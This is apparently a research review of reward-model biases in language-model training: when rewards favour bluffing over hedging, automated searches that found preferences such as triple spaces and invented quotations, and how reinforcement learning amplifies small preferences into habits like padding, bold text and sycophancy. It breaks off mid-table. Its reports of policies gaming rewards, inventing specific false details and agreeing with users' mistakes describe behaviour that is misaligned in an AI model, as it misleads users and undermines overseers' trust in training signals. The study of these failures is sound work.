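These judges are now two or three years old. A newer test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs wrong answers that begin with phrases like "It is definitively established that" with correct answers that begin with "It is possible that". The comparison is demanding, but it can't show whether a judge favors confident wording or penalizes hedging. A judge could also pass by always choosing the hedged answer, since that answer is always correct.

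### When bluffing pays

Suppose a policy has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. It can state the answer directly, which amounts to a bluff given its doubts, or add a hedge. Reinforcement learning will favor whichever wording has the higher average reward:

average reward = 0.6 × (reward if correct) + 0.4 × (reward if wrong)

Here are four invented rewards:

| Reward | Correct, direct | Correct, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, direct | Average if direct | Average if hedged |
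|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Penalty for any hedge | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.30 |
| Small credit for a warning | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| Large penalty for confident errors | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.20 | **0.48** |

A reward that depends only on correctness favors neither confident nor hedged wording. With a flat penalty for hedges, the policy gets a higher reward for sounding confident, however unsure it is. The Skywork Llama model applied roughly this kind of penalty on the math questions, scoring a hedged wrong answer above a direct one less than 1% of the time.

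A small credit for warning the reader satisfies Fein and colleagues' ordering, and yet bluffing still pays at 60%. The sizes of the gaps matter as well as their order. Let c be what a hedge costs when the answer is right, and g what it gains when the answer is wrong. Hedging pays if (1 − p) × g is greater than p × c, where p is the chance of being right. If g is positive, that means:

hedge if p < g / (g + c)

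With the small credit, g is 0.2 and c is 0.3, so the policy should hedge only when it is less than 40% sure. With the large penalty for confident errors, g is 1 and c is 0.2, which raises the threshold to 83%. The policy then does better to hedge at 60% confidence but to be direct at 90%, where directness earns an average reward of 0.80 and hedging earns 0.72. A reward like this makes the wording informative, because the policy hedges only when its confidence is below the threshold.

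Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about admitting ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess is worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for one researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

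*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes the training reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses λ. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only when the probability of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ). A policy that is 60% sure should answer when λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, but decline when λ = 2, where it is 67%. The paper suggests λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require 99% confidence.

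### Direct answers and empty hedges

A reward model that penalizes hedges may simply reflect a reasonable preference. Many users want a straight answer, and a chatbot that began every reply with "I'm not entirely sure" would annoy them without giving them any useful information.

The objection is right about empty hedges, but it confuses tone with calibration. Tone is how confident an answer sounds, while calibration is how well the stated confidence matches the facts. A calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it claims to be 60% sure. "It's a sprain, with about a 40% chance of a fracture" sounds blunt but states the doubt clearly. "It could perhaps be a sprain, though it's always hard to say" sounds tentative and gives the reader nothing to act on. A model can also express doubt without a hedge by being less specific, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of answering "Sometime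 in autumn" instead of "September 30".

In current models, a hedge is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss most of the errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the wording scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

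Some of the questions left out a detail needed to answer them, and the models got 52.0% of their attempts at these wrong. The models named the assumption they relied on, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 attempts (5.7%). Such a remark would have been far more useful than a general expression of doubt, because the reader could have supplied the detail. A reward model that lowers the score for any sign of uncertainty may discourage both kinds of statement.

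Rewarding hedging for its own sake would cause the opposite problem, too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against models that hedge systematically to get better scores from a judge. Each description is allowed a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, and every phrase over that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to 61% of its original value. This discourages models from hedging everything, but because it only counts phrases, it penalizes justified and unjustified hedges alike.

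*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards calibration more directly. The policy gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward combines correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

A policy that is 60% likely to be right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. When its stated confidence q equals its probability p of being right, the average reward is p², so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A policy that gives a certainly wrong answer and states 0% is perfectly calibrated but receives 0. The reward doesn't depend on tone, so a developer could train the policy to be as brisk as users like.

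This approach requires a way to check whether each answer is right. Developers use reward models mostly for questions that have no such check, and the score for a hedge on those questions still depends on how raters and judges react to it.

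## Searches for preferences nobody had listed

The experiments on length, lists, contrasts and hedges all tested features that someone already suspected. Such suspicions usually come from habits that people have noticed in chatbots, but a reward model may also favor things that nobody would think to test. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, scores some answers higher when they have three spaces between words instead of one.

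Researchers have looked for preferences nobody had listed in three main ways. Some use a language model to propose and refine features, some score every possible one-word answer, and others look for patterns in the preference data.

### Proposing and refining features

Wang and colleagues found the triple-space preference in the main experiment of *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They define a bias as a feature that the reward model favors and a strong LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors. They measure each feature's reward gain, the average amount it raises the score, the same way as in their formatting test. They also measure its judge win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

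A feature is a bias if its reward gain is above 0 and its judge win rate is below 50%. The team searched 20 topics separately, since a reward model may favor a feature only for certain questions, as it did with lists in how-to answers. For each topic, the search works as follows:

1. Six open language models answer questions on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the scored answers and proposes features that distinguish the high scores from the low ones. The researchers reversed the scores it saw, so that it would look for flaws in the answers that had really scored best. They also didn't mention reward models, in case it simply listed biases it had read about.
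3. A language model merges similar proposals, leaving 64.
4. A language model adds each feature to existing answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
5. The search keeps the features that best combine a high reward gain with a low judge win rate, and a language model writes four variations on each. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat, for five rounds of testing in all.

The team retested the remaining features on new questions with three rewriting models, then removed duplicates and kept only the features people would find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven of the topics. On a final set of unseen questions, 10 of the 17 passed a strict statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows the six most related to wording or self-presentation, with the range of results across the three rewriting models.

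| Topic of the questions | Feature | Reward gain | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Short quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in parentheses | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis without bias | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36% to 41% |
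| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9% to 36% |

Several of these features make an answer sound more authoritative without supporting it. In one pair, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll only on its website. In the original answer, the chatbot said it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten version added that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said, "That's false."

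Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader pattern, so they wrote their own feature: adding specific, invented details about the fictitious event that were not obviously false. This raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge chose the invented version only 15.6% of the time. For a single pair, a gap that size would mean a predicted 93% chance that raters choose the invented version.

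This result depends less on the judge's preferences than the others do, because details about an event that never happened are false. But the reward model may have had no way to detect that the events were fictitious. Specific detail usually improves an answer, so a reward model that can't check facts will tend to reward invented detail too.

The other reward gains are less certain because the team saved money by using the original answer as the version without the feature, so only one version in each pair had passed through a rewriting model. Reber and colleagues' second rewrite is meant to prevent the errors this can cause. Using three rewriting models helps, but all three could improve an answer in similar ways.

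Many of the original answers were bare refusals, and almost any sensible addition might raise their scores. The largest gain among the ten confirmed biases, from 2.46 to 3.20, came from telling believers in conspiracy theories that they could see a mental health professional if the topic distressed them. In one printed example, the whole original answer was "I can't help with that." Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would show how much of the gain came from the advice itself.

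Other teams also search without a prepared list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used explanations of 50 scored pairs to find six suspect patterns in RM-Mistral-7B, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty stated in numbers. The last pattern suggests that putting a number on doubt could raise a score even where "I'm not sure" would lower it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for its failures.

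### From typos to triple spaces

The triple-space preference came from a chain of variations that began with one typo in a sampled answer.

| Round | Feature | Reward gain | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Second | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Third | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Fourth | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

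The first two features lowered the score and probably survived only because the judge rated them so poorly. A search that tested each proposal once and kept the successes would have ended there. Wang and colleagues compared their five-round search with three-round and one-round versions, each testing 320 features per topic. The five-round search found the most biases and the strongest ones, but the team ran each version only once.

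The preference also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised scores by 2.37 on questions about conspiracy theories and lowered them by 3.68 on requests for workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive for 11 of the 20 topics and clearly negative for seven. The average over all 20 was about 0.07, so a test on a broad mixture of questions could easily have missed the effect.

Nobody knows why the reward model favors extra spaces, and a policy might never learn to use them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a policy sometimes writes, and none of the sampled answers on political opinions had triple spaces. Only 1.6% of the sampled answers about made-up events had an uncited quotation, but a policy could still write one during training.

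### Scoring every one-word answer

A search can cover every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

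Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

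Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary terms for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, and that reward models therefore learn to penalize the words themselves. A contrast or a hedge could likewise score higher or lower depending on whether it appears more often in the answers raters prefer or in those they reject.

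The rankings contain some evidence about style. The Gemma model scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun fits the question. More common words also tended to score higher. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the researchers found this in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for a version about the "worst" thing. They suggest this preference may contribute to the generic prose of many chatbots.

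These preferences may come from the language models on which reward models are built. When reward models shared a base model, they ranked tokens somewhat more alike than their benchmark results would predict. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same exhaustive search, together with controlled training runs, to study this inheritance.

One-word answers can't contain a list, a contrast or an argument, and there are too many longer answers to score them all. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 17 quadrillion three-token answers. To search longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one token for another that raises the score.

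For the Gemma model, this search found "\*\* LOVE \*\*", where the asterisks are Markdown for bold. It scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone, a gap that would correspond to a 99% preference among raters. Like Zhou and colleagues' scores for unfinished answers, these scores are a poor guide to how the model scores complete answers. Longer searches often ended in ungrammatical strings, including one that closed with "Cheers friend!" These strings are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about which of two sensible paragraphs would score higher.

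*UNMASK* (2026) searched for features that separate chosen from rejected answers in RewardBench 2. Most of the features it found were structural, such as the number of list items or whether an answer passed a certain length. A search over words can miss these features because no list of words or phrases can express them.

### Finding patterns in preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched the data instead of a reward model. They took seven preference datasets, left out questions with objectively correct answers, and used a sparse autoencoder to find how paired answers tend to differ.

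First, an embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other describes how the two answers differ, but in a form nobody can read. The sparse autoencoder, a small network, then learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable components. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 components per dataset and about four for any one pair of answers. One component might represent using more emoji, and another might represent refusing the request.

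GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a component was strong and described how the answers differed. A smaller model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the team dropped components whose descriptions didn't match. About 20 of the 32 components remained in a typical dataset. The team then used a regression, adjusted for length, to estimate how each component changed an answer's chance of being chosen.

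The table shows some of the results for style, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More often chosen | Less often chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusals (−31) |
| Reddit comments | Definitive, unqualified answers (+8); slang and informal language (+7) | |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Direct advice in place of a clarifying question (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
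| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definitive opinions (−8); declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing (+12) | Paragraphs in place of bullet points (−48) |

The only preferences consistent across the datasets were for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Preferences about tone varied much more. When the team measured a dozen features the same way in five datasets, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favored an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest penalty of the dozen features.

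The results for confidence also depend on the setting. Reddit users favored unqualified answers and HH-RLHF raters disliked uncertainty, but PRISM raters disliked definitive opinions. PRISM's organizers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, where stating an opinion bluntly is different from stating a fact bluntly. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, which could learn either a compromise between the raters' preferences or a preference that varies with the topic.

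Annotators within a single dataset disagree too. Of the datasets in the table, Community Alignment has the strongest preference for bullet points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs.

As in other studies of existing pairs, a component may only correlate with the real reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the answer suggested renting or buying secondhand. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even where it matters, and could learn from HH-RLHF to penalize all uncertainty.

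The components capture only part of what determines people's choices. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.77. They did nearly as well as the reward model on Arena votes but achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over chance on HH-RLHF.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes written principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method in five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier one. The written principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and did not include Arena voters' preference for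 Markdown.

A sparse autoencoder can also go inside a reward model, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). The autoencoder's components then describe what the model uses to calculate its score, which may differ from what raters cared about. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable components that raise a reward model's score, but had less success than with their evolutionary search.

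### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it is likely to miss | What language models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Reward scores and many rewritten answers | Features that are absent from the sampled answers; preferences that the judge shares | Propose features, rewrite answers and judge them |
| Scoring every token | Reward scores | Anything that takes more than a word or two | Nothing |
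| Sparse autoencoder on preference data | Labeled preference pairs | Rare phrases; differences between the data and what a reward model learned from it | Describe the components and check the descriptions |

None of these methods is well suited to finding a preference for "X rather than Y". A single token is too short to contain the phrase. A sparse autoencoder with 32 components is limited to the most common differences between answers, and an embedding may barely change when one clause does. The evolutionary search could find the phrase only if it appeared in the sampled answers or in a later variation.

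Wang and colleagues tested that first step by planting known preferences in a reward model's scores, such as one for answers that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". The proposing model could name the planted feature even when random noise was much larger than the feature's effect. It did best when the feature was neither very common nor very rare, so it could miss a habit found in nearly every answer. Preference data likewise can't show a preference for a feature that both answers in every pair have.

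### Judges with preferences of their own

The evolutionary search uses an LLM judge as its standard, so it also misses any bias the judge shares with the reward model, however strong. The LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored flattering answers far more often than people did. In Peng and colleagues' Mandarin test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred unneeded contrasts to plain statements, so a search that used it as the judge would discard that preference as harmless.

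Wang and colleagues' results include a possible example. Ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by 0.88 to 0.96, one of the most consistent effects in the study. But the judge's win rate was exactly 50% with all three rewriting models, so the phrase didn't count as a bias. As with contrasts, the harm would come from repetition, which a judge that sees only one pair of answers at a time can't detect.

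The judge's dislikes can also distort the results. In most pairs, the judge rejected explanations of technical terms in parentheses, which someone new to a subject might welcome. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. They print randomly chosen pairs so readers can decide for themselves. Their argument is convincing for triple spaces, which almost nobody would want, but weaker for matters of taste.

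The other two methods don't need a judge to decide which answer is better. Movva and colleagues rely on people's choices and use language models only to name the patterns. Christian and colleagues compared the rankings of ten reward models with rankings based on 1.8 million votes from a website where people rank things and concepts. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models placed it 320th on average, and five of them put "Unconditional love" at the top. These standards have their own faults, since raters can reward confident errors and visitors to a ranking website aren't a representative sample.

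Wang and colleagues checked their candidates by hand only after the judge had filtered them, so the check could remove false alarms but couldn't recover preferences that the judge shared with the reward model. To find those, people would have to compare pairs for some of the features that raised the reward and the judge preferred.

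## What a model learns when it is trained on such a reward

A reward model's preference for triple spaces affects users only if a chatbot starts writing them. Training can cause this even when the preference is slight, because it amplifies small differences in score. Several teams have trained models on rewards with known preferences to see how much training amplifies them.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

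In reinforcement learning, the policy tries to raise its score without drifting too far from the model it started as. Developers usually measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Training then tries to maximize:

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the score of an answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing it, π(y) is the policy's probability of writing it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

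For the best possible policy, r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, the policy could do better by writing the first more often and the second less often. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), so the result applies to both methods.

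Now take two answers that differ only in one feature, such as a bold heading, which adds δ to the score. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything they share:

odds of the feature after training = odds before training × exp(δ / β)

Suppose the score gap δ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. A gap of 0.3 means raters choose the version with the feature 57% of the time, a mild preference. But training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20. If the starting model uses the feature in 5% of its answers, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 20 to 19, and the feature appears in 51% of answers.

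The multiplier is so large because β is small. When β is 1, the odds are multiplied only by 1.35, the raters' own odds of preferring the feature. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this form for a choice between two answers. When β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.35 to the tenth power, or about 20.

The table shows the share of answers with the feature after training, for the same δ of 0.3.

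| Share before training | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 13% | 51% | 96% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99% |

The top row is why training might never produce triple spaces if the starting model doesn't write them.

### What the formula assumes

The formula describes an optimal policy, but training runs usually stop before reaching one. Doubling every score also has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β from one project means little in another unless their reward models spread scores equally widely.

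The simple version with δ also assumes that answers with and without the feature otherwise score alike. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version without that assumption. In the notation used here, the odds grow by this ratio:

average of exp(r / β) over answers with the feature ÷ average of exp(r / β) over answers without it

Both averages are over the starting model's answers. Because the exponential gives more weight to high scores, a feature can spread even if it lowers the average score. For example, suppose β is 0.1, every answer without a list scores 0, and 90% of answers with a list score −0.2 while the other 10% score 0.5. Answers with a list score 0.13 lower on average, yet training multiplies the odds of a list by about 15, because the policy learns to write the rare kind of list that scores well.

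Shapira and colleagues tested whether the score gap predicts the direction of change, using agreement with a user's mistaken belief as the feature. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As n grew in best-of-n sampling, the share of agreeing answers rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

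The direction of a change is easier to predict than its size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces systematic shifts in raters' choices through the same formula, concludes that researchers have to measure the size in each case.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem if the raters share the preference, because even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favor answers to which language models assign high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Such answers are already common before the model is trained on the reward, so even a modest preference can make them dominant.

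### Longer answers in 2023

Length was the first case of this effect that researchers studied in detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used human comparisons of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and synthetic conversations (RLCD).

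To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. The win rates below compare trained policies with the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models simulating human raters.

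| Data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain within length groups | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Training on a reward for length alone worked about as well as training on the learned reward model on all three datasets, which suggests that the policy learned little else from these reward models that the simulated raters valued.

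The simulated raters may also have favored length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53%.

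A stronger penalty limits the habit, but it also limits useful improvements. Singhal and colleagues raised it from 0.04 to 0.12, and WebGPT answers grew to only 120 tokens. The gain in reward fell from 0.82 to 0.20, and simulated raters preferred the policy trained with the weaker penalty. This trade-off follows from the formula, because a larger β shrinks the effects of useful and stylistic improvements by the same factor. On RLCD, the stronger penalty didn't shorten the answers.

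These results come from older reward models. The newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested penalized padding in math solutions, so a policy trained on them might not learn to pad.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

A reward model can also learn a preference from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained the format they were studying. They added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of this kind.

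| Planted pairs, as a share of the original data | Version with bold text wins | Version with a list wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | (not reported) | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is only about 500 pairs, but the planted pairs were the only ones that contained the format, and all of them favored it. In ordinary data, some raters reject the answer with the list, so it might take many more pairs favoring lists to produce the same preference.

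Zhang and colleagues then measured how far a policy would exploit the reward model that had both planted preferences. As n increased in best-of-n sampling from a Llama chat model, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are moderate, although the reward model favored bold text and lists in at least 80% of the test pairs. The answers in a best-of-n sample also differ in content, which can outweigh the formatting.

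Best-of-n sampling is also limited to features that appear in at least one of the n answers. If 5% of a model's answers have the feature, the chance that a sample of 16 includes one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Training doesn't have this limit because it changes the model that writes the answers.

The team started from a model that rarely used bold text and compared three training methods, each with the same total number of prompts. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers and the reward model ranked them once. In iterative DPO, the policy wrote new answers in each of three rounds, and in PPO it wrote new answers throughout training.

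| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

With iterative DPO, the share of answers containing bold text rose from about one in 270 to more than one in four. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, left open what over-exploiting a reward would look like with this method. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that offline DPO does exploit a preference, though less than methods that keep generating new answers. They argue that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than improve its content, so repeatedly scoring new answers quickly reinforces the formatting.

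Iterative DPO also helped spread the format because the team replaced the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures drift, with the latest policy after each round. Under the formula, each round multiplies the odds again. In the earlier example, a feature that began in 5% of answers would reach 51% after one round, 96% after two and 99.8% after three.

Only part of the increase came from the planted pairs. In another test, DPO with a reward model that had seen no examples of bold text or lists still made a Llama chat model use both more often. Zhang and colleagues also list a policy that other researchers trained from the same starting model on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained on the planted preferences.

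### A model that judged its own moral arguments

Experiments with planted preferences show what happens when researchers already know what the reward favors. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind experiment, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) instead asked for good arguments and then looked at which style the policy learned.

Gemma 4 4B, a small open model, served as both the policy and the judge. A larger model extracted 156 moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and a logic program checked that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma. For each dilemma, the policy wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs in each set of eight, in both orders, using a list of 15 qualities that included relevant premises, clarity and answers to likely objections. If its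 verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

In a separate test on arguments written by people, the judge usually agreed with human raters, so it wasn't obviously bad. It chose the argument they preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where its verdict was the same whichever argument came first. Where people's preference was strongest, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time.

The model went through the dilemmas twice during training, and the researchers compared its second set of arguments with its first on 101 features of layout, grammar and tone. By the second pass, the model had adopted the style of a verdict. It used "because" and "though" less often, wrote shorter sentences and stated more obligations. In an early argument about a state execution, it wrote that a person has dignity "because it is a rational agent". In a later one, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

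Use of "must" and "should" increased the most, by 1.01 standard deviations. Much of that increase came with a rise in average answer length from 780 to 1,078 words. Adjusted for length, the increase was 0.26 standard deviations. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so the policy didn't simply stop expressing doubt.

The reward favored "must" and "should" more than any other feature in the register. The correlation between how much the reward favored a feature and how much that feature changed was 0.61. Half of the features that changed in all three training runs were clearly associated with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction.

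The change was much smaller than the formula predicts at the optimum. An argument with one standard deviation more of these words had a reward 0.12 higher, and β was 0.02. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, the formula therefore predicts a shift of about 0.12 / 0.02, or 6 standard deviations. The actual shift was about 1, which leaves out any change during the first pass but still suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum. The formula also assumes a fixed reward, but here the judge changed along with the policy.

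Some features became more common without being rewarded, such as bullet points, which the reward slightly disfavored. They may have appeared alongside other features that the reward favored, or the few bulleted arguments that scored very well may have had a large influence, as in the example of the high-scoring lists. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

The judge favored longer arguments, so the researchers penalized each argument according to its length relative to the other seven in its group. This removed the advantage of being longer than the others. But the penalty couldn't stop the whole group from growing, because it stays the same if all eight arguments become 100 words longer.

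The team then tested the policy on tasks it hadn't trained on.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Policy sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
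| Policy picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgment didn't improve. It was as sycophantic as before, questioned the user's framing less often and did slightly worse on fables. Someone who tested only whether its verdicts were stable would have concluded that training had helped.

The figures for indirect advice and framing depend on which model judges the replies. Each version of the model scored its own replies, so the team had a larger Gemma model with 31 billion parameters score them again. By its scores, indirect advice fell from 11.2% to 0.6% and acceptance of the user's framing rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. Both changes were in the same direction as in the self-scored results, but the rates of accepting the user's framing were very different. The other three results don't depend on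 a judge.

Training also seems to have brought out a style the model already had. When given four suitable examples, the untrained model gave indirect advice only 0.1% of the time, and swapping the options changed 2.1% of its verdicts. This fits the formula, in which training makes existing kinds of answers more common.

A second run used synthetic dilemmas and produced most of the same register, so the language of nineteenth-century novels wasn't the cause. The team ran each version only once, on one small model, and nobody rated the policy's arguments by hand. No run used a fixed outside judge, so the verdict-like register could come from rewarding good arguments in general or from letting a model reward itself.

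### Style features inside the model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what training changes inside a model. They left the original weights of two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) unchanged and trained a small add-on network that could only turn the components of a sparse autoencoder up or down at one layer. They could then see which components the add-on used to fit the preferences in a version of UltraFeedback labeled by the reward model ArmoRM.

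A language model sorted the components by their descriptions. "Style" covered things like Markdown, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics. In the smaller model, the add-on raised style's share of the active components by 155% and lowered alignment's share by 44%. In the larger model, it raised style's share by 256% and lowered alignment's by 54%.

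Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the add-on's effect on one group at a time and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model better separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

| Model | Full add-on | Without its effect on alignment features | Without its effect on style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
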